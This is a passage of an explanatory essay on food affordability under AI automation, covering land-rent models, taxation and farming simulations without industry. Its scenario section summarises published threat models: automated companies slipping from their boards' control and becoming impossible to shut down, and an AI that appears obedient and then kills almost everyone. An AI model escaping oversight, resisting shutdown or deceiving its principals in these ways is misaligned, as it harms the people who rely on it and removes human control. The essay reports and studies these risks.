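Better technology can restore the wage measured in goods. If A rises by about 58 percent, output reaches 100 times its old level and the wage returns to its old level. But rent also rises to 100 times its old level. The wage divided by the rent is 6 × W/L, which doesn't depend on A, so no general improvement in technology can restore the wage measured in land.

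| | Before | 100 times the labour and equipment | The same, with better technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Wage, in goods | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Rent per acre | 1 | 63 | 100 |
| Land that a day's wage rents | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

This worker could still afford bread. The average acre of American cropland rented for $160 in 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), so someone who earns $160 a day could rent an acre for a year with one day's wage. After the expansion, and without the better technology, the worker earns about $101 a day and the acre rents for about $10,100 a year. A day's wage then rents about 40 square metres for a year, which is enough land to grow the wheat for 56 loaves on the high-yielding British farm described earlier.

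Labour and equipment would have to grow about 4,000-fold before the average American could no longer rent enough land with a day's wage to produce a day's bread, which is about 1.4 loaves for someone who eats nothing else. But one of the poorest workers, earning $2 a day and facing the same rents, would reach that point once labour and equipment had grown 50-fold.

### How much income people would need

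The same model gives a test of whether people as a group could pay for the land that feeds them. If land earns a share c of total income Y, total rent is c × Y. If growing everyone's food takes a fraction f of the land, the rent on that land is f × c × Y. People can afford this rent if their share of total income, from wages, transfers and property together, is at least f × c.

If food needs half of the land and land earns a tenth of all income, people need 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent of all income, to pay for that land. The half is an assumption, and the tenth matches the share that Korinek and Suh gave their fixed resource. In the worked example, people supply one hundredth of the labour after the expansion, so their wages come to 0.6 percent of all income. They would need the other 4.4 percent from transfers or property.

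Economic growth makes food easier to afford only if the cost of food grows more slowly than output. If land rents grow as fast as output, the land that feeds people costs the same share of income however rich the economy becomes.

The test covers only land. Bread also requires fertiliser, electricity, milling and transport, which automation might make cheaper, and people need land for housing as well as food. The test also treats people as a single buyer. If they together received 5 percent of income but most of it went to a tenth of them, many could still be starving. The land may also be in another country, whose government can ban exports.

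In another respect the 5 percent figure is probably too high, because farmland is cheap compared with other land. Renting all of the roughly 380 million acres of US cropland at $160 an acre would cost about $61 billion a year, or around 0.2 percent of US GDP. The cost would approach 5 percent only if the owners of machines came to want ordinary fields almost as much as city sites.

Land's share of income could also change. The formula in the worked example keeps it at 10 percent, but *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows that the effect of automation on rents depends on how people respond to cheap goods. Suppose machine-made goods fall to half their price. If people buy less than twice as many, they spend less on them in total and have more money left to bid for land, so rents rise. If they buy more than twice as many, rents fall. Transfers also push rents up when the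 recipients spend more of the money on land than the people it came from would have, and some of the benefit then goes to landowners.

### Comparative advantage

Some economists reply that people would still find well-paid work, because even very capable machines can't do everything at once. The economist Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion essay republished in 2026. In one example, the same computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The computer's owner earns more by using it for engineering, so the human doctor sees the patient. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that a doctor who sees the patient gives up less than the computer would.

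People could still have jobs, but the jobs might not pay enough to live on. Suppose computing power became so plentiful that the computer time needed for one medical appointment was worth only $5 in its best alternative use. An appointment with the computer would then cost about $5, and a human doctor, whose appointments are a fifth as valuable, could charge only about $1. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) compares workers to horses, which kept their comparative advantage when engines arrived but lost much of their economic value.

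Smith, Restrepo and Barnett disagree about what happens to the value of computing power as it becomes more abundant. Smith argues that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for it, so using computers to replace people will always mean giving up something valuable elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing power levels off, and so do wages. Barnett expects scarce land and energy to eventually lower wages.

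Smith argues that comparative advantage protects people only when machines are limited by something people don't need, such as computer chips. If AI companies could always turn more energy into more computing power, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks this is unlikely because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years and governments would probably step in before people starved. But in the republished essay he calls for laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy, so the optimistic argument about jobs also depends on who gets the land.

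People might also keep paying for work because a human does it, as with live music. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference of this kind could keep labour's share of income high, if people eventually had all the machine-made goods they wanted. The essay concludes that this probably won't happen, because other things, including natural resources, will also stay scarce, and time spent at a concert can't be spent on machine-made entertainment that may be much better. It estimates that American wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP, and a few stars could take most of any increase.

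### Growing food on less land

If farmers could grow the same food on half the land, the share of income that people need would halve, from 5 to 2.5 percent in the example. Korinek notes that high land prices have encouraged inventions that save land, such as skyscrapers. Rising rents would give farmers and plant breeders a similar incentive.

Farm yields have grown slowly compared with the changes in the models. In the worked example, a day's wage rents one hundredth of the land it used to, so yields would have to rise a hundredfold to make up the difference. According to FAO, farm output per hectare has grown by about 2 percent a year since 2000, and at that rate a hundredfold rise would take about 220 years. AI might speed up plant breeding considerably, but sunlight and space would still limit how much wheat a hectare can produce.

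Eating crops now grown for animals could save land much faster. Factories can also grow edible protein from bacteria, using hydrogen made with electricity. This needs far less land than growing soybeans, but the factories would compete with data centres for power.

So far, farm rents show no sign of a squeeze. American cropland rents fell from $161 an acre in 2025 to $160 in 2026, according to USDA. USDA's *Land Values 2026 Summary* (2026) reports that farm real estate, which includes buildings, rose 3.4 percent to $4,500 an acre. Midwestern farmland lost value after inflation, but some lenders quoted in Farm Policy News' *Inflation-Adjusted Midwest Farmland Values Fall Most Since 2016* thought investment in data centres, solar and wind farms had helped to hold prices up. Rents are a better guide than land prices to the current cost of growing food, because a buyer may pay extra for a field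 in the hope of selling it later for a data centre.

### Owning land and shares

Someone who owns enough land to grow their own food doesn't need to worry about rent, and landowners as a group would do very well in the worked example. If output starts at 1, wages total 0.6 and rents 0.1. After the expansion, the same people's wages fall to 0.38 but rents rise to 6.3, so their sum rises almost tenfold. This is the increase that Restrepo describes. A worker without land gets none of it and earns 37 percent less than before.

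Shares could serve the same purpose as land. In the example, about 89 percent of all income after the expansion comes from machines and other equipment. A public fund that owned 6 percent of this equipment would receive slightly more than 5 percent of all income, enough to pass the test if the fund divided the money evenly.

Private ownership is much less even, and automation could concentrate it further. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that capital has so far needed labour, so when rich people invested more, wages rose as well. Full automation would break this link. They expect inequality to keep growing, with the descendants of today's most patient AI investors owning more and more. Poor families often have to sell what they own in an emergency. A family that sold its field after a bad harvest could never afford to buy it back if rents then rose 63-fold.

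Inequality also depends on whether the people who own land have most of the other purchasing power too. In Song's model, what a person can obtain depends on a weighted average of their land and their other purchasing power. If the two are weighted equally, someone with average purchasing power and no land gets half as much as someone with average amounts of both. Dividing land equally can even increase inequality if the present owners are otherwise poor, as it would if a reform took fields from smallholders and gave them to well-paid city workers.

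### Taxing land and machines

Governments could tax part of the income from land and machines and pay it out as transfers. They now rely heavily on wage taxes, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that the maximum revenue from these taxes, as a share of output, falls to zero as labour's share of output does. Benefits funded by wage taxes would therefore run short just as more people needed them.

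Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving towards taxes on consumption, which people who live on rents and profits also pay. Such a tax could make bread more expensive, so they combine it with an equal payment to everyone. At a rate of 20 percent, someone who spends $50 a day pays $10 in tax, while someone who spends $5,000 pays $1,000. The first person gains if the daily payment is more than $10.

They also see a growing role for taxes on the rent of bare land. Heavy taxes on factories discourage people from building them, but taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. Such a tax would suit the food problem especially well because a government that takes a fraction f of all land rent collects f × c of all income, exactly what it costs to rent the land that feeds everyone. In the example, half of the rent comes to 5 percent of income. If rents rise, the revenue rises with them and still covers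 the cost. In practice, tax assessors would have to separate the value of the land from that of its barns and drains, and landowners would fight the tax.

Consumption taxes could also eventually fail. The few owners of AI companies might already have everything they want and reinvest nearly all their profits, so that most of the economy's output would never be sold to consumers. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more feeds people today but leaves less to grow for later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the capital each year. Under other standard assumptions, it is about 11 percent. If the capital earns 20 percent a year, even the lower rate would collect about a fifth of what it earns, far more than the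 5 percent needed to rent land for food.

Governments could buy shares in AI companies in advance through public investment funds. Korinek and Lockwood regard this as insurance against uncertainty about how AI will develop. Whether governments would keep paying people whose work they no longer needed is a political question, but some might not have the money to do so. A country that imported most of its food and whose machines belonged to foreign companies would have little land rent or profit to tax, and its people might depend on transfers from foreign governments they couldn't vote for.

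## Scenario studies and what they assume

Economic models can show how much income people would need to buy food, but not whether companies and governments would go on providing it. Some researchers have explored that question by writing scenarios, which are detailed stories of how an automated economy might develop. A scenario is useful for finding out what would have to be true for people to starve, or to eat well, after machines took over most work, but it doesn't show that its ending is likely.

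### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes a scenario called the "production web", in which people run out of farmland and drinking water although nobody set out to deprive them of either. It begins with software that helps managers run a company. The software turns out to do most of the managers' job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually these companies need nothing from the rest of the economy. They replace their workers but give them very generous retirement packages, and they sell people many goods at very low prices.

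At this stage of the scenario, most people have little to complain about. The companies then switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the records they need to follow what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Competition law doesn't help, because courts that judge harm by its effect on consumers find only low prices. By the time people agree that the companies are dangerous, their sites are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have any reason to please people, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as arable land, drinking water and oxygen.

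Critch tells the story in three versions. Managers lose their jobs first in one, and engineers do in another. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others have to follow or decline. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, which would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. All three versions end the same way, and Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one person wanders off for a while. Competition to produce more likewise keeps the economy on course, so repairing or closing any one company would change very little.

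The story doesn't explain whether the companies buy the farmland, seize it or ruin it with pollution. Each would require a different defence. For example, a farmer can refuse to sell a field but can't easily keep out fumes from a smelter upwind.

Solar panels on all the world's cropland would generate roughly 50 times as much electricity as the world does now, assuming about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and an output of about 100 kilowatt-hours a year per square metre. If the machine economy doubled electricity demand every year, demand would grow 50-fold in less than six years. Companies would presumably build in deserts first, where land is cheap and sunny, but they could build on fields close to cities and power lines much sooner than on the average field.

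### Would companies let their owners starve?

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that companies which served their owners wouldn't let this happen. Shareholders need to eat, so if food became desperately short, a company that worked for them would put as much effort into securing it as into building factories. It would also warn its board of the danger and try to reach an agreement with other companies. Christiano accepted that competition would make companies produce and save a great deal, but not that it would determine what they did with the proceeds. The story seemed to him to work only if the machines had stopped doing what their owners wanted, which is a familiar technical problem rather than a new economic one.

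Critch answered that companies could drift away from people's interests in small steps, each approved by the board. Suppose an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check what it wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cuts them back, even after a warning that decisions will then match its wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but none will do so alone, and competition law may hinder an agreement. Critch also warned against treating a system that almost always does what people want as if it always did. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, while doing the same with 1 still gives 1.

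That arithmetic applies only if nobody corrects the errors along the way. Bread would become expensive long before the last field disappeared, so even an inattentive board would have reason to intervene. Critch's story therefore assumes that boards have lost the ability to give orders, as well as the habit. Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about terminology. Christiano would call such a company plainly misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what its owners want, whereas Critch was willing to call it imperfectly aligned.

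If looking after people made a company much less competitive, companies that didn't do it would take over. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. In Christiano's example, most owners save 99 percent of their income, while others save 95 percent and spend the rest on themselves. Christiano estimated that the second group's share of the economy would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If each group's wealth grows at a rate proportional to the percentage of income it saves, the share falls by only about a third.) The second group would still be thousands of times richer than when it started. If it began with 10 percent of all income and its share halved, it would have the 5 percent that pays for everyone's farmland in the earlier example.

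Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but thought that a small disadvantage could matter early on. A country that tolerated companies devoted purely to expansion might pull ahead, and its rivals would then copy those companies. Christiano asked why such companies would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. They didn't settle this. Another participant argued that a few governments could force a slowdown if their AI advisers told them the truth, since those governments control much of the world economy and have regulated companies over far smaller dangers than extinction.

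Christiano's argument is persuasive about shareholders but doesn't cover everyone. A company that faithfully serves its owners will secure food for them, but someone without shares, land or a job has, in Sen's terms, no entitlement to that food unless a transfer provides one. Companies that obey their owners perfectly could even outbid that person for farmland.

### Outbid in a rich economy

People are useful to the economy today both as workers and as customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that consumer spending equals about 70 percent of American GDP, and that about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. If machines did most of the work, money would by default stop flowing to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what those workers want.

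Kulveit and colleagues describe two results, the milder of which is "relative disempowerment". In it, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, and live on investments, government payments or a basic income, but they control a shrinking part of a fast-growing economy. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve vast computing projects that no person understands or wants. Everyone could be well fed, but Kulveit and colleagues still count this as an enormous loss because people could no longer choose what the economy was for.

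In the "absolute disempowerment" scenario, people struggle to meet basic needs even as total economic output grows. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so food becomes unaffordable. Markets may also stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because serving machines pays better. Goods that take a lot of resources become expensive first, and some necessities eventually become unavailable. Things that mainly take thought to produce, such as high-quality entertainment, might be almost free even while people lack enough food.

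The outbidding works as it does in the models of land and wages. The loss of supply chains needs more explanation, because small customers are still worth serving if they pay enough. For example, a town of 50,000 people has bakeries even though it makes up a negligible share of the world economy.

Shared infrastructure is more vulnerable. Suppose a railway costs $100 million a year to keep open. Grain shippers pay $30 million of that to move a million tonnes, and other freight customers pay the rest. If the factories along the line move away, the grain shippers have to cover the full cost. Their cost per tonne rises from $30 to $100, which adds about 5 cents to the price of the British loaf described earlier. Shoppers with a decent income would hardly notice the increase, but a family living on $2 a day would, and if enough families bought less grain, the cost of carrying each remaining tonne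 would rise again. This kind of failure mainly threatens people who are already poor or who live somewhere remote.

Owning part of the automated economy might not preserve people's influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Millidge, who notes that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting far ahead. The aristocrats didn't go hungry, though, so the example fits relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment.

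### Governments that don't need their citizens

A government could keep people fed by taxing machines and distributing the money, but Kulveit and colleagues question whether it would have much reason to. Governments have always needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need may have done more than elections to make them treat citizens decently. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies wouldn't need a productive population. It would also have little to fear from food riots, because its automated police wouldn't refuse orders and it might use surveillance to stop protests before they began.

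The closest existing examples are rentier states, which depend largely on revenue from oil or similar sources. According to Kulveit and colleagues, their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Rentier states have a mixed record on food. Kuwait has long provided its citizens with subsidised staples, while many people in oil-rich Equatorial Guinea are poor. Oil money seems to make a government less dependent on its citizens without determining how it will treat them.

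Pensioners are a more hopeful example. They do little paid work, and many pay little income tax, but rich countries support them generously. They also vote, and their children work and pay taxes. Those protections would be much weaker if elections no longer mattered and their children had no work either.

Transfers could themselves weaken people's position. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government gains power over people when it becomes their main source of income. Few people who rely on a government to pay for their food can switch to another the way a worker can switch employers.

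The form of the transfer therefore matters. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* lists three possibilities: cash, free public services that could include food and housing, and capital such as shares in an index fund. Cash buys less if food prices rise. Free food avoids that problem, but the government must be able to deliver it as well as willing to pay for it. Shares could keep paying dividends even if the government lost interest in its citizens, unless it confiscated the shares or their owners had already sold them.

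Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own and requiring people to oversee critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits usually reduce growth somewhat, so countries that adopted them could fall behind those that didn't.

### Switching the machines off

If automation threatened people's food, they might try to shut down the automated systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that this could become impossible in practice. In their scenario, competition pushes companies to let AI make decisions, and business speeds up until only more AI can keep pace. AI systems go from writing emails to running supply chains too large for any person to manage. Eventually, essential infrastructure and markets "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse". By then, people have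 lost the skills to take over and depend on the systems for their livelihoods. They compare this to the power grid, which nobody can shut down without doing immense harm.

They support this claim with reasoning rather than measurements or a model, although the claim resembles David Manheim's more general argument that complex technological societies become fragile. The disruption from withdrawing AI would depend heavily on what people switched off and how fast. Replacing one company's ordering software over two years would cause minor disruption, but turning off the software in every mill, depot and lorry overnight could empty the shops within days. A government might also have intermediate options, such as going back to an older version of the software or changing over one region at a time while its neighbours sent food.

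The claim also assumes that nobody keeps a fallback. A bakery could keep manual controls and pay a few people to practise using them, but competition would put pressure on it to cut that expense. A law requiring every bakery to keep a fallback could remove much of that pressure, at least until bakeries faced cheaper imports from a country without such a law.

Dependence on AI would also make other problems harder to fix. In the third version of the production web scenario, governments leave the companies alone partly because fighting them would deprive so many people of their means of survival.

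### Two endings with a basic income

People can also be very well provided for and still be in danger. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an American company that builds AI far more capable than people, and gives it two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers distrust. In the "slowdown" ending, it pauses to build a more trustworthy one.

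People's incomes follow much the same path in both endings until 2029. Many people lose their jobs in 2028, but AI systems in government manage the change so skilfully that people are happy to be replaced. GDP and tax revenue soar, and politicians become unusually generous to those who have lost out. By late 2029 in the race ending, poverty has ended, and most people either pretend to work or live on "an incredibly luxurious universal basic income". The AI then covers the prairies with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and hunger plays no part in the scenario.

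In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, both American parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. Basic income and foreign aid end poverty, even in developing countries. Everyone has "enough", but inherently scarce things such as Manhattan penthouses move further out of most people's reach. Some people do makeshift government jobs. Almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, which Kokotajlo and colleagues compare to the situation of a poor country that sits on giant oil fields.

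Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments in this position would neglect their citizens. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a better outcome, but they assume that politicians get excellent advice from an AI that serves the public's interests, and that the tiny group controlling the AI lets the payments continue. The foreign aid in their scenario requires even more goodwill, because recipients can't vote in the countries that pay for it.

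Neither ending describes who grows and delivers the food. Robots and AI systems do almost everything else, so presumably they do this too. In the slowdown ending, large AI systems in data centres normally control the robots, but a robot that loses its internet connection switches to a smaller onboard AI that can handle most simple jobs. Such a robot might keep stacking shelves through a network failure, as long as it had electricity.

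### A plan for a slower transition

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, which also produced these two endings, published a more hopeful scenario called *AI 2040*. It recommends, rather than predicts, a "Plan A" in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and spend the extra decade making it safe. According to Rodriguez and Cox's podcast summary, the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Governments cap total computing power, and companies trade the right to use it. This funds a "citizen's dividend", and people have more than enough to meet their material needs.

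The average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, so even someone with a hundredth of the new average would have twice today's average. Whether that person could afford food would depend partly on land rents. If American farm rents also rose 200-fold, the land needed to feed someone only bread would cost about $2,900 a year, even at the British farm's high yields, compared with less than $15 now. Someone on an ordinary American wage could pay that, but someone on $2 a day would depend on the dividend.

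The dividend is smaller for people outside America, including those in countries where food takes up the largest part of household spending. According to a comment on *Job less utopia*, the plan uses the smaller payment only because it seemed more plausible.

Critics have concentrated on the plan's politics. Scott Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America "makes only good choices" in the scenario, while other countries behave as they naturally would and sometimes try to thwart it. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the writers should have stated their political assumptions, and asked why they hadn't considered that the US government might take over the AI companies. In that case, the dividend might depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the government.

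Another commenter noted that the plan puts little weight on the chance that a small laboratory works out how to build superintelligence without huge amounts of computing power. If one did, the right to use computing power might lose much of its value, and the dividend could shrink. The plan's writers give it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

### Comparing the assumptions

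The table uses a scenario's own name for its outcome when the scenario gives one. "Entanglement" refers to the dependence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, and "presumably" marks an inference from how much work machines do.

| Scenario | Who owns production | Where people's income comes from | Who maintains food supply | Fallback | What prevents correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production web | Automated companies with human boards | Retirement packages | The companies | None described | The companies are well defended and supply basic needs |
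| Relative disempowerment | People own some capital, and AI systems command a growing share of resources | Investments, transfers | Markets, presumably | None described | People lose influence over markets and governments together |
| Absolute disempowerment | AI systems command most resources | Too little to compete for land and energy | Markets, until other uses pay better | None described | Governments no longer need their citizens |
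| Entanglement | Competing companies | Automated businesses | AI-run supply chains | None, because people have lost the skills | A shutdown would cut off livelihoods |
| Race ending | Investors on paper, the AI in practice | Luxurious basic income | Robots, presumably | None described | People trust the AI and couldn't overpower it |
| Slowdown ending | AI companies and their investors | Basic income, aid, some government jobs | Robots, presumably | Robots can do simple jobs offline | Few people control the AI |
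| Plan A | Dozens of AI companies | Citizen's dividend | Mostly machines, presumably | AI development stays reversible | Little, while the agreement holds |

In most of these scenarios, including the ones that end well, people rely mainly on something other than wages, so losing wages doesn't determine whether they eat. The production web scenario depends on boards losing control of their companies. If the boards kept control, the companies would at least feed their shareholders. Absolute disempowerment occurs only if land and energy prices rise faster than people's incomes and governments let this continue. A large enough transfer would turn it into relative disempowerment. Entanglement would be much less dangerous if people had kept a working fallback.

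Distribution doesn't affect the outcome of *AI 2027*, because people are rich in both endings and only the AI's aims differ. Plan A also includes generous transfers, but they depend on two rival governments keeping an agreement for years.

The warning signs would also differ. Statisticians could detect approaching absolute disempowerment by comparing land rents and food prices with the incomes of the poorest people. A regulator could test for entanglement by asking a mill to run for a day without its software. Boards could check whether they still controlled their companies by giving an unwelcome order, such as to sell a profitable site. None of these tests would reveal the danger in the race ending, where food is plentiful and the AI follows orders until it attacks.

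### Doubts about the scenarios

All of these scenarios assume high automation, but experts disagree about whether it is coming. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes two camps. One regards AI as a normal technology that will raise productivity and gradually move workers into other jobs, while the other expects it to hollow out the working class within a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will be gradual because organisations take decades to absorb a new technology, even when it improves quickly.

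Slow change would give governments time to reform taxes and food companies time to build fallbacks. It would undermine *AI 2027*, in which machines take over within a few years. It would weaken the argument of Kulveit and colleagues less, because that argument requires only that machines keep replacing people, at any speed. Slow change might even be harder to resist, because the people who could run a mill by hand would have retired before anyone needed them.

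The scenarios of hardship from Critch, Kulveit and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues also lack estimates of how much food people would lose, how quickly, and in which countries. A temporary shortage of fresh fruit and a permanent loss of grain would both fit parts of their descriptions.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11 percent chance. Critch's three versions of the production web partly avoid this problem, because an ending can be likely even if no single route to it is. But this works only if the routes are really different. All three depend on unrestrained competition, so an effective agreement between governments could block them all.

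## Simulations of food supply without electricity or industry

Researchers have simulated how a long power outage would affect harvests, deliveries and trade, to estimate how much food people would lose. Such an outage is related to the disasters in the scenarios. The simulations are much more informative about how much food there would be than about who would get it.

### How dependencies add up

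*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) gives a general reason to worry about such failures. New technology usually builds on older technology, and firms prefer whatever is most efficient, so a system comes to depend on more parts while its owners get rid of the spares. Manheim hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse eventually becomes almost certain.

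A family farm once needed a blacksmith, draft animals and people to run it. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work, but the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour, since neighbours rarely had the same loss at the same time. A modern farm may need positioning satellites, chip factories, an internet connection and distant servers that calculate how much water each field needs. If the servers went down, a maize farmer might not know where to irrigate, or might not be able to turn the water on. Manheim thinks the danger probably isn't critical yet.

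A simple formula shows how the risk grows. Suppose a system needs all of its parts, and part i fails in a given year with probability Fᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that at least one part fails, and stops the whole system, is:

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ)

Here 1 − Fᵢ is the chance that part i does not fail during the year, and ∏ means that these chances are multiplied together. If a bread supply chain had fifty essential parts and each failed in 1 percent of years, the chance that none of the fifty fails in a given year would be 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so bread would stop in about 40 percent of years. Cutting that to 1 percent without backups would require each part to fail only about once in 5,000 years.

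Backups are a much easier solution. If every part has a backup that also fails in 1 percent of years, independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. The chance that this happens to any of the fifty pairs is then about 0.5 percent. Even that overestimates the risk, because a part that broke in March may be working again when its backup breaks in October.

| Backup for each of the fifty parts | Yearly chance that the system stops |
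|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Independent of the main part | 0.5% |
| Shares a tenth of the main part's failures | 5% |
| Fails whenever the main part does | 40% |

A common-cause failure, which disables a system and its backup together, can remove the whole benefit of the backup. A second control computer protects a mill well against a broken circuit board, but if both computers run the same software, a faulty update stops them both. If only a tenth of failures are shared, the system is ten times as likely to stop as it would be with independent backups.

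The formula is a worst case because it treats every part as essential. Real bread supply has far more than fifty parts, yet it doesn't stop every two or three years, because shops can switch bakeries and bakeries can switch mills. The formula also leaves out how long a stoppage lasts, so a lost afternoon of baking counts as much as a bakery that never reopens.

### Why owners miss the danger

Firms often don't know what their suppliers depend on. Manheim recounts that car makers had tried to protect themselves against component shortages, but the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut a factory that turned out to make the pigment for all their suppliers of metallic paint. A supermarket that buys bread from three bakeries could have the same problem if all three used the same ordering software.

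Even a firm that knows about a weakness may not fix it. If a bakery fails, its owners lose at most the bakery's value, but the town loses its bread, so the owners have reason to spend less on backups than the town would want. Manheim calls resilience a public good for this reason and expects too little investment in it.

A moderate amount of investment might make a large failure worse. Firms fix the faults that happen often, so the remaining faults are rare, and in the years between them people build more that depends on the system. A mill whose software has worked for fifteen years has little reason to keep paper records or staff who remember using them. When the software fails, the older method may be several generations out of date. Manheim argues that collapse happens only if people can no longer return to something simpler and failures either spread between systems or share a cause.

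### What would refute the hypothesis

Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis fails if any is false. One is that technology will continue to make at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, more efficient but less resilient. Some technology already improves both efficiency and resilience, such as software that spreads its work over many computers and keeps running when one breaks.

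Weak points must also stay hard to find, because owners could cheaply protect any they knew about. Better tools could make this assumption false. Manheim mentions mathematical proofs about software, which might guarantee that one system has no hidden dependence on another.

The third assumption, that growth won't make resources overabundant, is the most doubtful in a highly automated economy. Manheim contrasts the engineer Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", where resources grow much faster than demand and leave plenty for robustness, with the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of simulated human minds, where fierce competition uses up the surplus. Cheap machines alone therefore wouldn't guarantee robustness. For example, a bakery in a price war might use a cheap second oven to bake more bread instead of keeping it as a spare.

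### Harvests without industry

A loss of industry, meaning a lasting, widespread failure of electricity and the factories that depend on it, would be an extreme common-cause failure. A severe solar storm, a cyberattack on many power grids, or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stayed home could cause one. So could nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, which send out a pulse that damages electronics.

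Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how a worldwide loss of industry would affect wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. They divided farmland into squares about 9 kilometres across and compared each square's yield around 2010 with its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. No world map of farm machinery exists, so they inferred its use from how farmers till the soil. For each crop they then fitted an equation of this form:

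ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input or a feature of the climate or soil, and each β measures how strongly it is associated with yield. Because the left side is a logarithm, adding a given amount of an input multiplies the expected yield by a fixed factor. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the equations to 80 percent of the squares and tested them on the rest.

The simulation of a loss of industry uses the equations with changed inputs to predict new yields. In the first year, farmers lose all irrigation that needs powered pumps, but tractors keep running because stored diesel would last farms about a year. Fertiliser use falls to about 12 percent of normal, which is the surplus left from a typical year's production. People slaughter most farm animals for food and keep cattle that can pull ploughs.

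Once the stocks are gone, farmers have no factory fertiliser, pesticides or working tractors. Their only added nitrogen comes from the manure of their draft cattle. With one animal for every 5 hectares, the manure supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, compared with roughly 200 on the high-yielding British wheat farm described earlier.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks are gone |
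|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do well at first because bacteria in their roots supply nitrogen, but their yields fall sharply when the tractors stop. Losses also depend on how industrialized a region's farming is now. They reach about 48 percent in North America and Oceania once input stocks are gone, and up to 75 percent in parts of Central Europe. In Africa, where many farmers use few industrial inputs, they average about 26 percent.

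These losses would be catastrophic, but the world might still have enough food. Suppose cereal harvests fell by 45 percent, from the 3,000 million tonnes that FAO expects for 2026 to 1,650 million tonnes. That would be about 200 kilograms per person, or around 1,800 calories a day if people ate all of it. Other crops would add to this, while seed and spoilage would reduce it. Most people could survive on such a diet if the grain reached them. That would require a huge change in how grain is used, since much of the harvest now goes to animals and industry.

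The real losses would probably be larger than the simulated ones. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable worldwide data on seed, tools or farmers' skills, and they expect most of the missing factors to increase the losses. For example, farmers buy new hybrid maize seed every year because saved seed gives a poorer crop. If seed companies stopped working, there might not be enough seed from traditional varieties to plant all the land.

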